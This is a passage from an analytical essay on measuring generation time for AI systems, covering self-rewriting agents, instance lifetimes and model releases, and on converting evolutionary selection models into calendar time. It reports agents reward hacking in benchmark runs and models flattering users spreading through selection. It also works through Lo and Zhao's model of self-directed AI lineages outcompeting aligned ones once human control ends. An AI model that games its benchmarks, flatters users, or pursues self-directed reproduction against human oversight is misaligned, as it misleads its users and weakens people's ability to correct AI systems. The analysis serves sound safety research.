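A model can write a change to an agent's code in minutes, but testing it takes much longer because the new agent has to work through a set of tasks. Srikanth and colleagues report that evaluation costs far more than proposing a rewrite, and Weng and colleagues also name it as their main cost. In both systems, testing time limits how quickly agents can change, as it would in Hendrycks's scenario.

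Quicker tests would shorten the generations, but they would also let through more changes that do not help. About a quarter of the rewrites that AIDE2 graded and rejected had beaten the current best agent on the scores the agents could see, and lost only on the hidden data. The hidden grade is noisy too, as Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as within the noise, and the average accepted gain was only 0.011. If the system accepts a rewrite that scored well by luck, every later agent descends from it.

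### What code carries and what stays in the weights

Swapping the model inside an agent shows which improvements belong to the code. Zhang and colleagues did this with the original agent and the best one from each run:

| Benchmark | Model in the agent | Original code | Evolved code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
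| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the run) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalize across models. The SWE-bench results support this, but the Polyglot results hardly do. On Polyglot, the evolved code raised o3-mini's score to about where the Claude models started, but raised the Claude models' scores by little more than a point, so the code may mostly have made up for weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

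AIDE2's results are similarly mixed. On the programming-contest problems, Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap model, running the evolved code beat the much stronger Claude Fable 5 running the original code. On a set of machine-learning competitions, the evolved code did not clearly improve Fable 5's results.

Code can also carry tendencies that matter for safety. Srikanth and colleagues counted an agent as reward hacking when it sped up a small program in an isolated test, but the program crashed or lost most of that speedup in a real training run. The rate fell from 55 percent (21 of 38 cases) for the original agent to 32 percent (12 of 38) for the final one, with the same model in both. AIDE2 never selected for this change, and Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which rewrites caused it.

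Some inherited code has no effect. The final AIDE2 agent has a rule for penalizing suspiciously high scores, but a replay of the test runs showed that the rule had never changed the agent's choice. Other code lets an agent learn during a run without passing on what it learned. When at least 15 percent of its attempts crash, the final agent shows the model up to three recurring error messages. Its offspring inherit this code but not the messages, which belong to a single run.

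The model's general knowledge, reasoning ability and tendency to follow what it reads stay in the weights. Anthropic describes Claude Code's memory as context, not enforced configuration, and warns that the model follows long instruction files less reliably and may choose arbitrarily between contradictory rules. Two agents with identical notes but different models can therefore behave differently. *Skill-Pro* found that one small model relied on a particular stored skill much more heavily than other models did.

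### The four questions

Agent code has the clearest parentage of any candidate so far. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive records each agent's parent and every change to the code. Notes and skills are harder to trace once a system pools them, because one skill may combine lessons from hundreds of users' agents.

Inheritance is also simple, because copying a file reproduces it exactly. The copy includes any changes the parent acquired during its life, and in Lo and Zhao's model, inheriting such changes can speed up adaptation.

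Whether traits affect the number of descendants depends on who does the copying. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that solves half its tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves a fifth, if neither has offspring yet. Each working offspring lowers the parent's chances, and after ten, the stronger agent is slightly less likely to be picked than the weaker one with none. This keeps one successful line from taking over, so the simple takeover formula would overestimate its spread. By contrast, a project's instruction file spreads to every new teammate whether or not its advice is good.

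Most new agents leave no offspring. In AIDE2, 92 of the 99 rewrites left none, and all 14 offspring of the last accepted agent failed. Using the 1.9 hours between rewrites as the generation time would therefore give 99 generations instead of seven.

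## Counting instance lifetimes as generations

An agent that rewrites its own notes or code is still one agent until someone copies it. But operators run thousands of instances of a popular model at once, starting and stopping them all day. Starting an instance therefore looks like a birth, which would make a generation about as long as an instance's life.

### How an instance starts and ends

An operator loads a model's weights into a server's memory. The weights don't change during a conversation, and one loaded set can serve many conversations at once. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes servers that group active requests and produce one more token for each at every step. "One running copy of a model" could therefore mean the loaded weights, a conversation, or a single call in which the model reads the text so far and adds to it.

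Lo and Zhao avoid this problem by defining an instance as a fixed amount of computing power. The conversation, or session, is the most natural unit for measuring lifetimes because it has its own history. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026), a study of Microsoft 365 services, defines a session as the ordered series of model calls that share an identifier.

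Two sessions with the same weights and instructions start out almost identical and differ only in the history each one accumulates. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* traced one coding session in which the operator's standing instructions and tool descriptions made up 99.7 percent of the text at the first step. Later, the session's own history made up 84 percent.

The end of a session is harder to identify. A programmer may leave one open overnight and continue in the morning. In the service behind the same study, the server discards its working state after five minutes without a call, and the next call has to process the text again. This happened at least once in 59.4 percent of 35,037 coding sessions. No model was running during those gaps, but the sessions had not ended. The study recommends that operators add a "waiting" state between "running" and "finished".

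### Measured lifetimes

Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed durations in *TraceLab*. They collected 4,265 sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex from 43 developers. They divide each session into requests (tasks from the user) and each request into steps (one model call and any tools it uses).

| Unit | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Model's working time in one step | 4.9 seconds | 1.3 minutes |
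| One request, until the agent stops | 38 seconds | 44 minutes |
| One session | 5.1 minutes | 206 hours (8.6 days) |

The longest time in the table is about 150,000 times the shortest. The developers sampled came from the researchers' own circle, but the figure for requests agrees with a much larger sample. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

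Ordinary chats are hard to time because nothing marks the end of a conversation, but individual replies are easier. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that 78 percent of ChatGPT turns in one week of June 2026 used no external tool. Most of those replies probably took a single call lasting seconds, although the user could return to the conversation weeks later.

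Johnston and colleagues also report that OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of Codex turns a day. That total adds together the time of agents working in parallel, so it equals about three agents running around the clock, not one agent running for three days.

Some single runs do last many hours, but the agent is not always working the whole time. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), five autonomous research agents each worked for 6.5 to 11.7 hours before finishing a first draft. One of them also spent up to 6.3 hours waiting for its usage limit to reset. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work for about a minute to several days. Of the 158 runs by OpenAI's Astra model that they could classify, 14 appeared to finish and then slept.

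Generation time is an average, so it depends on how session length is measured. The average session in Zhu and colleagues' data lasted 8.2 hours, while the median was about five minutes, because a few developers left sessions open for days. Waiting for people took up 92 percent of all session time. The average falls to about 40 minutes if only the time when the model or its tools were working is counted, and to 1.8 hours if each pause is counted as at most an hour. The same sessions could therefore support a generation time of anywhere from five minutes to eight hours.

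### The case for instances

Instances are the AI population that people interact with. If a model flatters its users, the total amount of flattery depends on how many conversations it has, not on how many versions its developer has released.

Instances also compete for limited resources. Each one uses computing capacity that an operator could give to another, and a paused coding session still occupies the private workspace that holds its files. When customers switch models, instances of the new model become more common and instances of the old one rarer. Lo and Zhao describe AI systems as replicating through deployment, which starts new instances.

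Instances need a data center and an operator to reproduce, but that alone doesn't rule them out as reproducers. Viruses need a host cell to copy them, and they still evolve. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Individuals*, calls viruses and genes "scaffolded reproducers" because they depend on outside machinery. A parent also doesn't have to pass on any of its own material. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, points out that an infected cell makes a retrovirus's offspring entirely from the cell's own materials, so instances can't be ruled out just because they share no physical parts.

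The difficulty is that, in Lo and Zhao's description, AI systems also vary through training. When a company starts a thousand instances from the same weights, it makes a thousand copies with no new inherited differences, so copying and variation happen in separate events.

### Dandelions, aphids and aspens

Biologists have argued for decades over whether copying of this kind is reproduction. Gorelick (2012) warns that if population biologists cannot systematically distinguish individuals and generations, others can question their science. The hardest cases are organisms that make new bodies without sex.

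The hundreds of trunks in an aspen grove can all grow from one root system. In 1977, the plant ecologist John Harper distinguished the ramet, a physical shoot that could live largely on its own, from the genet, the genetic individual that came from one seed. Each trunk is a ramet, and the whole grove is a genet. A botanist may therefore find hundreds of births in a grove when counting ramets and none when counting genets.

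In the same year, the ecologist Daniel Janzen argued in "What Are Dandelions and Aphids?" that evolutionary biologists should treat all the clones from one fertilization as a single individual with scattered parts. Dandelions can make seeds without fertilization, and aphids reproduce without mating for part of their life cycle, so the offspring are clones of their mother. A dandelion, on this view, is "a very large tree with no investment in trunk, major branches, or perennial roots". Its seeds spread the individual over more ground, and the new plants are growth rather than offspring.

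Janzen's view fits AI instances well. The weights correspond to the genet and the running instances to its ramets, so starting more instances makes the model bigger without producing a new generation.

Godfrey-Smith rejects Janzen's view as a general rule. If genetically identical copies never count as offspring, bacteria don't reproduce when they divide, except when a substantial mutation occurs. Yet if only one of two strains in a dish tolerates a toxin, that strain multiplies and takes over, which is plainly natural selection.

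His other reason is that clones aren't identical, because DNA copying makes errors. Godfrey-Smith estimates about 1.8 new single-letter mutations each time a human cell divides, so two cells whose last common ancestor lived 40 divisions ago would differ at about 144 places. *Was Dan Janzen (1977) right about aphid clones being a "super-organism"* raises the same issue for aphids, because Janzen's argument assumes that members of a clone have identical genomes.

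This second reason does not apply to AI instances. Computers can copy a file of weights exactly, and the weights don't change during a conversation. Janzen's argument is therefore stronger for AI models than it was for dandelions.

Bacteria are still a problem for this view, since they show that copying without novelty can count as reproduction. But each bacterium comes from an earlier one, so a mutation in one passes to all its descendants. Godfrey-Smith makes a similar point about strawberries, which spread by runners. If the plants vary, produce different numbers of runners and pass on their variations, they can evolve even if one prefers to call the process growth. A new AI session normally starts from the operator's stored files, not from an earlier session, so it inherits no variations from one.

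For multicellular organisms, biologists can also look for a bottleneck, a stage at which the life cycle narrows to a single cell. Godfrey-Smith considers it a sign of reproduction because everything in the new body grows from that cell, so a small mutation in it can have large effects. A dandelion seed has a bottleneck because it develops from a single cell. An aspen shoot has only a partial one, since it grows from a root that is narrower than the tree but many cells wide.

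An AI session also begins with a bottleneck, which consists of the weights and a page or more of instructions. A change to either would affect everything the session does. But nothing that happens in one session alters the files the next one starts from, so earlier sessions cannot pass anything through the bottleneck.

### From a thousand instances to a million

Suppose a company launches a model at midnight with 1,000 instances, and demand raises the number to 1,000,000 by the following midnight. That is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings (2^10 = 1,024), with one every 2.4 hours.

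If these instances were dividing bacteria, the day would contain ten generations. A mutation in the first division could be present in 512 cells by the end of the day, and selection could favor it in every later round. On Janzen's reading, the AI instances have gone through no generations, because they are all one individual that has grown a thousandfold.

The growth curve alone doesn't show which of these readings is right. By the growth-rate definition, the generation time T is ln R0 / r, where R0 is the number of successors each instance leaves and r is the growth rate, here ln 1,000, or 6.9 per day. If every instance leaves two successors, T is 2.4 hours and there are ten generations. If every instance leaves ten, T is 8 hours and there are three generations. The count of ten therefore depends on assuming that R0 is 2, which is right for bacteria because they split in two, but instances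 don't split.

Instances also end during the day. If each one lasted five minutes, close to the median session that Zhu and colleagues measured, the operator would have to start about 42 million of them to produce this growth. At that length, 288 lifetimes would fit end to end in one day.

| Reading of the same day | Generations |
|---|---|
| The instances are parts of one growing individual | 0 |
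| Every instance is an offspring of the stored weights | 1 |
| Every doubling is a generation | 10 |
| Every five-minute lifetime is a generation | 288 |

The two larger counts would be right only if changes could build up along a line of instances. They can't here, because all 42 million instances start from the same file. If one instance handles a customer unusually well at 3 a.m., the instances that start at 4 a.m. are no better as a result. The choice between zero and one matters much less, since selection has no second round to act on under either count.

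A program that copied itself could produce real generations. Müller and colleagues cite systems that have copied themselves to other computers. If each copy made further copies, ten doublings could be ten generations, and later copies would inherit any change made to the weights or code along the way. Exact copies would also form a line of descent, but there would be no differences between them for selection to act on.

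### Selection without new types

Selection among instances can still change which existing models are common. For example, 1 percent of instances might run model B and the rest model A. If customers prefer B and the ratio of B to A doubles every week, then after ten weeks the ratio will have gone from 1:99 to about 10:1, and B will account for 91 percent of instances.

If B flatters users more than A does, the average user now encounters considerably more flattery, even though neither model has changed. Such a shift matters to anyone studying how AI systems affect the public. The shift takes ten weeks whether a session lasts five seconds or five days.

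But the process stops once nearly every instance runs B, because there is almost no variation left for selection to act on, and further copying will not produce a model C that flatters even more. Bacteria would keep producing new variants as they multiplied, whereas a new type of instance has to come from training or from changes to the instructions and notes that instances read.

### The four questions

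An ordinary instance has no parent instance, only stored weights that it shares with thousands of others. A subagent, which another agent starts and writes instructions for, is a partial exception. It has an identifiable parent and may inherit something from it, but it typically reports its result and ends without starting successors.

An instance acquires differences of its own through its history, but it normally doesn't pass them on. It also has no descendants, so its traits can't affect how many it leaves. The model's traits do affect how many instances operators run, but in that case selection acts on the model.

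A long life is often a sign of success for an animal, but not for an instance. An instance that runs for an hour may have had a harder task or got stuck. Anthropic notes that a more capable model may finish the same work faster, which shortens its turns. When Claude Code stops to consult the user, it is most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of such stops).

Most instances do not become parents, because an ordinary session leaves behind only a transcript, which no later session reads.

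### When an instance does qualify

The answers change if an instance leaves something behind that later instances start from. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), a coding agent ran unattended for tens of hours. It became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops, so the experimenters restarted it every hour. Five minutes before each restart, the software prompted the agent to update its memory files, which the next session could read. A 30-hour run would contain 30 consecutive sessions, each after the first with an identifiable predecessor and possibly different notes. Each session starts when the last one ends, so the time from one session's start to the next is the same as a session's lifetime, one hour.

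In *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026), the length of a session differs from the time between versions of the model's notebook. After each session, a separate call gives the model the notebook and the conversation, and the model returns edits to the notebook. If a user talks to the assistant for five minutes every morning, the notebook changes once a day.

A single chain of sessions isn't reproduction. Godfrey-Smith compares reproduction with metamorphosis, in which many of an animal's cells may die as it takes on a new form. Because the old form can have only one successor, the number of animals can't grow, and one type can increase its share only as the population shrinks. Restarting a session every hour is much the same, and so is having software replace a long session's history with a summary. In the coding sessions studied in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, 99 percent of these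 summaries cut the text by more than 70 percent, but each session continued as the same session.

The chain becomes a family tree when several new instances start from copies of the same changed notes, as can happen with a shared instruction file. The generation time is then the average age of the notes when someone starts a new instance from them.

Changes to the weights can also create a line of descent, although many instances usually share one offspring. If a developer trains the next version of a model on its 10,000 best-rated conversations, only the instances that produced those conversations have a descendant. If the training run took place three months after the conversations, the generation would last about three months, even if each conversation lasted only five minutes.

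## Turning generations into calendar time

The candidate generations last from seconds to about a year. Evolutionary formulas give their answers in generations. Multiplying by the generation time, T, converts these answers to calendar time if the selection advantage per generation does not depend on T, but it often does.

### How many generations an overtaking needs

Lo and Zhao prove a lower bound on how long a favored type takes to overtake a rival. Let z0 be the favored type's starting size divided by the rival's, and average the selection advantage over normal and shock generations. Then

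expected generations to overtake ≥ ln(1/z0) / selection advantage per generation.

If the favored type starts with one instance for every 100 of its rival's, z0 is 0.01 and ln(1/z0) is 4.6. With an advantage of 0.05 per generation, the bound is 92 generations. That is 46 years if a generation lasts six months, about 13 years if it lasts 53 days (the average gap between OpenAI's releases from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra), and 92 minutes if it lasts one minute.

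The proof tracks the logarithm of the ratio between the two types, which starts at −4.6 and has to reach zero, where the types are equally common. Each generation changes it by one of two amounts, depending on whether a shock occurs, and the average change is 0.05. By Wald's identity, a standard result about random walks, the average number of generations multiplied by the average change per generation equals the average total change. The total change is at least 4.6, so reaching zero takes at least 92 generations on average. It takes slightly more because the last change usually overshoots zero.

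The walk is uneven in the earlier example of a half-aligned and a fully aligned lineage. In a normal generation, the half-aligned lineage gains 0.054 on its rival in log terms. In a shock, which has a 5 percent chance of happening each generation, it loses 0.693, so one shock cancels about 13 normal generations. The average gain is only 0.0167 per generation. If the half-aligned lineage starts with one instance for every 100 of its rival's, it needs between 276 and 279 generations on average to catch up, so the bound is almost exact here. Individual outcomes vary widely, however. After 276 generations, the standard deviation of the log ratio is 2.7, more than half the distance the lineage has to cover.

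The bound also covers only the time until the two types are equally common, whereas the takeover in the first example ran from 1 percent of the population to 99 percent. Going from equality to a lead of 100 to 1 takes about as long again, so 92 generations become 184.

The calendar-time estimate is more sensitive to errors in the generation time than to errors in the starting share. It depends on the logarithm of the starting share, so a type that starts at one in 10,000 instead of one in 100 needs only twice as long. The estimate is directly proportional to the generation time, so replacing a year with a minute shortens it by a factor of more than 500,000.

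### Lo and Zhao's simulation

The bound compares two types, but a real population may contain many. In a simulation, Lo and Zhao start with 101 types of equal size, whose instances take the aligned action between 0 and 100 percent of the time. For the first 40 generations, humans cut the offspring of self-directed actions by 30 percent and reward the instances they judge to be aligned. They then withdraw the penalty and the reward, and the types continue to compete.

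The three cases differ in the chance of a shock, how much alignment reduces reproduction, and how accurately humans direct their help. In all three, a self-directed instance leaves 1.5 offspring in a normal generation, and AI systems cannot recover from a shock without humans. Selection eventually favors an aligned share of 48, 38 or 20 percent, depending on the case.

The aligned share approaches its final value slowly. Averaged over the first 50 generations after control ends and over 500 random sequences of shocks, it is still at least 87 percent in every case. The median time to come within five percentage points of the final value ranges from 600 to 2,200 AI generations. Lo and Zhao convert this to between 12 and 45 human generations at M = 50, or 50 AI generations per human generation.

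The delay could mislead an observer. In the model, humans eventually decline unless at least a third of AI activity is aligned. In the case where the aligned share ends at 20 percent, an observer who measured it during the first 50 generations would find it far above a third.

These times are much longer than 92 generations because an advantage of 0.05 is large for this model. Suppose the best type is half aligned, as in the example above. Its growth rate is only 0.0009 per generation higher than that of a type that is 60 percent aligned, so the ratio between them takes more than 1,000 generations to grow by a factor of 2.7. Selection removes the worst types early, but the remaining types are nearly as good as the best one and disappear slowly.

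The next table converts the bound and both ends of the simulated range into calendar time.

| Length of a generation | 92 generations (the bound) | 600 generations | 2,200 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 92 years | 600 years | 2,200 years |
| Six months | 46 years | 300 years | 1,100 years |
| 53 days | 13 years | 87 years | 319 years |
| One day | 3 months | 20 months | 6 years |
| One hour | 4 days | 25 days | 3 months |
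| One minute | 92 minutes | 10 hours | 37 hours |

The simulated times range from 10 hours to 2,200 years. Counting annual releases as generations would suggest that selection among AI systems is too slow to matter, while counting updates to an agent's notes would suggest that it could finish overnight.

### Advantage per generation and advantage per year

The table's arithmetic is correct, but every row assumes the same selection advantage per generation. With one-year generations, an advantage of 0.05 means that the favored type gains about 5 percent on its rival each year. If generations last one minute, the same advantage compounds 1,440 times a day and multiplies the ratio between the types by about 2 × 10^31 daily, which is faster than customers could switch.

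Suppose instead that the advantage is fixed at 0.1 per year, much as in the earlier example of an AI that rewrites its code every 2.5 seconds. Chevin's relation then gives these results:

| Length of a generation | Advantage per generation | Generations to overtake | Time to overtake |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.1 | 46 | 46 years |
| Six months | 0.05 | 92 | 46 years |
| 53 days | 0.015 | 317 | 46 years |
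| One day | 0.00027 | 16,800 | 46 years |
| One hour | 0.000011 | 404,000 | 46 years |
| One minute | 0.00000019 | 24 million | 46 years |

The number of generations now varies by a factor of more than 500,000, but the calendar time stays the same. The two tables agree at six months because 0.05 per half-year is the same as 0.1 per year. In every other row, the first table implicitly changes how strongly customers prefer the favored type.

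Generation time still matters after the conversion, because random changes accumulate faster when generations are shorter. By the rough rule used for releases, selection in a population of 1,000 needs an advantage of more than 0.001 per generation to overcome chance. An advantage of 0.1 per year is far above that threshold if generations last a year but below it if they last a day. The favored type could then lose by bad luck, provided that the whole population actually reproduces every day. Chance has no larger effect if the same individuals persist and each day is merely called a generation.

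### How fast alignment erodes

Lo and Zhao also ask what happens to alignment that humans have established by force once they give up control. If humans then help aligned and self-directed instances equally, a fully aligned instance gets no extra help, but alignment still reduces its fitness by a fraction c in every normal generation. The ratio of aligned to self-directed instances is therefore multiplied by 1 − c each time.

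With c at 0.05 and M at 50, the ratio falls to about 8 percent of its starting value (0.95^50) in one human generation. This ignores shocks, which affect both types equally. If 5 percent of generations had shocks, the typical result would be about 9 percent.

Lo and Zhao work this out only for M = 50, although they give 25 to 120 as the range for today's AI. The third column of the next table extends their calculation to both ends of that range. The last column assumes that the alignment penalty is 5 percent per year instead of per cycle.

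| M | Cycles in one human generation | Ratio left if c is 5% per cycle | Ratio left if c is 5% per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | One-year cycles for 25 years | 28% | 28% |
| 50 | Six-month cycles for 25 years | 7.7% | 28% |
| 120 | Three-month cycles for 30 years | 0.2% | 21% |

The ends of the range differ by a factor of about 130 if the cost per cycle is fixed, but if the cost per year is fixed, they differ only because one covers 30 years and the other 25. Alignment therefore erodes faster when M is larger, as Lo and Zhao state, if each cycle adds its own cost. Dividing the same year into more cycles would not by itself speed up the erosion.

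M has the opposite effect in one of their appendices. There, humans can either keep the skills to manage without AI, which reduces their offspring by 30 percent, or rely on AI and leave no offspring if it fails. Humans who keep these skills can also penalize self-directed AI, so control lasts only if selection preserves enough of them. In the example, this requires a chance of AI failure above 12 percent per human generation. If the chance is 1 percent per AI generation, 13 AI generations per human generation are enough. If it is 0.2 percent, 64 are needed.

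Lo and Zhao note that more AI generations preserve human control but speed up the erosion of alignment. Both effects depend on fixed rates per AI generation. If AI systems instead fail at a fixed rate per year, the chance of a failure in 25 years is the same however many AI generations occur in that time. The condition depends on the number of failures per human generation, so M matters only when a shorter cycle makes failures more frequent.

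Other parts of the model don't depend on how finely AI's growth is divided into generations. For example, one condition for AI to outgrow humans is that M times AI's growth rate per AI generation exceeds the human growth rate per human generation. If AI grows by 0.35 in log terms per cycle and M is 50, it grows by 17.5 per human generation. Splitting each cycle in half gives 100 cycles with growth of 0.175 each, and the product is still 17.5.

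### The limit on alignment

Lo and Zhao warn in a footnote that the limit on the aligned share, p/c (the chance of a shock divided by the cost of alignment), "is not invariant to changes in the time unit".

As the earlier example with shorter cycles showed, the result depends on which of the two a modeler converts. The cost c needs converting even though it is a fraction, because it compounds with each generation. An instance that loses 10 percent of its offspring in every three-month cycle falls 34 percent behind in a year.

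The table extends that example to cycles of 53 days and one day. It starts with the same 2 percent chance of a shock and 10 percent cost, here for one-year cycles.

| Quantities converted to the new cycle | Limit at one year | Limit at 53 days | Limit at one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both p and c | 20% | 19.3% | 19.2% |
| Neither | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Only p | 20% | 2.9% | 0.06% |
| Only c | 20% | 100% | 100% |

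If the modeler converts both losses and risks to calendar time, the limit falls only from 20 to about 19 percent, because the two compound slightly differently. A modeler who converts only one can wrongly conclude that selection favors almost no alignment or that the limit rules out nothing.

Each row describes a possible world. Both p and c need converting if shocks such as power shortages come from outside and helping humans costs a steady share of revenue. Only c needs converting if each new version brings a 2 percent risk of a shared fault. More frequent releases then cause more frequent failures, which make human help more valuable and raise the limit on alignment. Only p needs converting if an aligned lineage loses a tenth of its offspring at every release, for example because a safety review delays each launch. If both the risk and the loss of offspring come with each release, neither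 p nor c changes, and the limit stays at 20 percent.

The choice also affects how accurate human help must be. In the one-year version, assuming AI cannot recover by itself, selection favors some alignment only if human help has more than an 86 percent chance of restoring an aligned instance rather than a self-directed one. With three-month cycles, the threshold is still 86 percent if the modeler converts both quantities, but it is 95 percent if the modeler converts only p, a mistake in units that might lead a regulator to abandon a workable policy.

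The same mistake lowers the calculated amount of AI independence that would eliminate alignment. In the one-year version, selection stops favoring alignment once an AI lineage's own ability to recover from shocks reaches 20 percent of what humans can provide. With three-month cycles, converting both quantities puts this threshold at 19 percent, while converting only p puts it at 5 percent.

### When selection really acts once per generation

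Sometimes the selective advantage is fixed per generation, and the first table of timescales applies. For example, a farmer who saves seed from the best plants selects once per harvest, so the crop improves about twice as fast with two harvests a year as with one.

An AI developer could be in the same position. Suppose a company builds several candidate versions at each release and bases the next release on the one that scores best in user tests. If flattering versions score better, each release shifts the lineage toward flattery. Releasing twice as often doubles the number of shifts per year, even if customers never switch companies. AIDE2 selects the same way when it tests a rewrite.

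Lo and Zhao's model has this structure because it assumes that selection acts once per cycle. The model can apply to a shorter cycle if that cycle has its own round of competition, and if shocks and costs are estimated for its length. Lo and Zhao don't estimate shocks or costs from data, and they describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not quantitative forecasts.

Many systems will have an advantage of both kinds. Let a be the advantage that acts at each replacement, let b be the advantage that accumulates per year, and measure T in years. The total advantage per year is a/T + b, so

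time to overtake ≈ ln(1/z0) / (a/T + b).

With a = 0.05, b = 0.1 and the same starting ratio of 1 to 100, overtaking takes 31 years with annual replacement, 23 years with replacement every six months, about 10 years with replacement every 53 days, and three months with daily replacement. The two kinds of advantage contribute equally when the replacement interval T equals a/b, which is six months here. When replacement is much slower than that, the time to overtake depends mostly on b, and changing T has little effect. When replacement is much faster, the time is nearly proportional to T.

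However, a falls as T shrinks toward zero, because choosing the better of two candidates requires evidence that takes time to collect. A developer who replaces a model every six months can compare months of customer feedback, whereas one who replaces it every night has only a day's worth. The nightly choice will be closer to random, so the advantage per replacement will be smaller. Automated tests are faster than customer feedback, but they still took most of the time between generations in the agent experiments. The three-month figure for daily replacement is therefore valid only if a test can distinguish the candidates within a day.

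Observations can help to distinguish selection at each release from selection through customers' steady preferences. Over roughly the same year, Anthropic's Opus line advanced through generations six times as fast as its Haiku line. If a trait such as flattery increased in both lines, selection at each release should have increased it about six times as much in Opus, while steady customer preferences should have increased it by a similar amount in both. The two lines also differ in price and customers, so the comparison would be imperfect, but it would be more informative than assuming either answer.

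### Measured rates that depend on the interval

Paleontologists and archaeologists encountered a related problem with rates of change. A common unit for these rates is the darwin, a change by a factor of e (about 2.7) per million years. In 1983, the paleontologist Philip Gingerich showed that measured rates are higher over shorter intervals. According to *Three modes of evolution* (2024), rates of change in fossil series are inversely proportional to the length of the interval. Total change is about as large over 100 years as over 100,000, so the rate measured over 100 years is about 1,000 times higher. Over even longer intervals, rates are inversely proportional to the square root of the interval, as they would be if traits followed a random walk.

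Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, found a similar pattern in human technology. He compared 573 rates of change from archaeological records of objects such as arrowheads, pots, pipes and houses with 503 rates for animal bodies. When the measurement interval is ten times longer, the typical rate falls to about a quarter of its value for technology and about a sixth for animals.

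| Interval | Technology: rate | Technology: change over the interval | Animals: rate | Animals: change over the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a month | 76,104 darwins | 1% | 76,104 darwins | 1% |
| One year | 21,989 darwins | 2.2% | 14,707 darwins | 1.4% |
| 1,000 years | 349 darwins | 42% | 61 darwins | 6.2% |

Technology typically changes by 2.2 percent in a year. A pot that thickened at that rate for 1,000 years would end up about 3.5 billion times as thick, but the actual change over 1,000 years is typically 42 percent. Each rate is correct for the interval over which researchers measured it, and the error comes from applying it to the other interval.

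The pattern arises partly because changes reverse direction, so a trait that grows one year and shrinks the next has a high yearly rate but little net change. Perreault adds that traits stop changing once they work well, while the time in the denominator keeps growing. Some of the pattern may also be an artifact of plotting a ratio against its own denominator, which Hunt (2007) lists among the proposed causes in *Rates of Phenotypic Evolution*.

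The generation time of culture is unclear, since people can copy a pot from a neighbor as well as from a parent. Partly for this reason, Perreault measured rates of change in darwins rather than in a unit based on generations. As a check, he converted the rates to change per generation, assuming 20 years for human culture, and technology still changed faster than animal bodies. The conversion mainly affected short-lived animals, because their yearly change is spread over many more generations. A conclusion about AI is safer if it holds in both calendar time and generations.

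Gingerich (2001), in *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process*, prefers to measure evolution per generation because natural selection works from one generation to the next. His unit, the haldane, is a change of one standard deviation per generation. He reports each rate with the logarithm of the interval over which it was measured, so that readers do not directly compare a rate measured over ten generations with one measured over a million.

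An AI forecast should account for the period over which a model's advantage was measured. Suppose a new model gains 0.1 on its rival, in log terms, during its first week on sale. Stating the advantage as 0.1 per week puts it in calendar time rather than generations, but multiplying by 52 to get 5.2 per year assumes that the first week is typical. Early customers may be the most enthusiastic, and the rival may cut its price or release a new version a month later. An advantage measured over several months would probably be smaller per week and more useful for a forecast over years.

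Combining different versions can cause the opposite error. *Time averaging slows down rates of change in the archaeological record* shows with mathematical models that change appears slower when objects from different periods end up in the same layer or archaeologists group them together. AI usage statistics can have the same flaw when a company reports one figure for a model name that covers several dated versions. A trait that changed sharply between versions will then seem to have changed gradually, and an advantage estimated from those figures will be too small.

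## Allowing for how much changes in one generation

A forecast also has to allow for how much changes in each generation. A hundred generations that each raise a trait by 1 percent multiply it by 2.7, while a hundred that each raise it by 0.01 percent add only 1 percent in total. Plant and animal breeders estimate the change with the breeder's equation:

response = heritability × selection differential.

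The response is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. The selection differential is the gap between the chosen parents' average and the whole population's average. Heritability is the fraction of that gap that reappears, on average, in the offspring.

Suppose the maize in a field averages 200 cm and a farmer saves seed from plants that average 220 cm. The 20 cm difference is called the selection differential. If heritability is 0.4, the next crop averages 208 cm. The other 12 cm of the parents' lead came from better soil or more sun, which seeds don't pass on. With a heritability of 0.04, the same farmer would gain only 0.8 cm per harvest.

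In AI development, luck on a test has the same effect as the better soil. Suppose a developer's candidates average 50 percent on a test and the best one scores 60. If half of its lead is luck, copies of it with small random changes will average about 55, a response of 5 points. A test half as long might let the developer run twice as many generations a year. But if luck accounts for three quarters of a 10-point lead on the shorter test, the response falls to 2.5 points, and the yearly gain is the same as with the longer test.

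### Random mutation and deliberate design

The breeder's equation leaves out any new change that arises between parent and offspring. Harris uses the more general Price equation, which is the sum of a selection term and a transmission term. The selection term is the selection differential, and the transmission term is the average change from the selected parents to their own offspring. For the maize, selection adds 20 cm and transmission subtracts 12 cm, leaving the same 8 cm.

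Random mutation usually makes the transmission term slightly worse, because more mutations reduce fitness than raise it. Mutations are also rare. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, cite a rate for plant, animal and fungal cells of at most one error per ten billion DNA letters copied. At that rate, baker's yeast, whose genome has about 12 million letters, would divide about 800 times between mutations.

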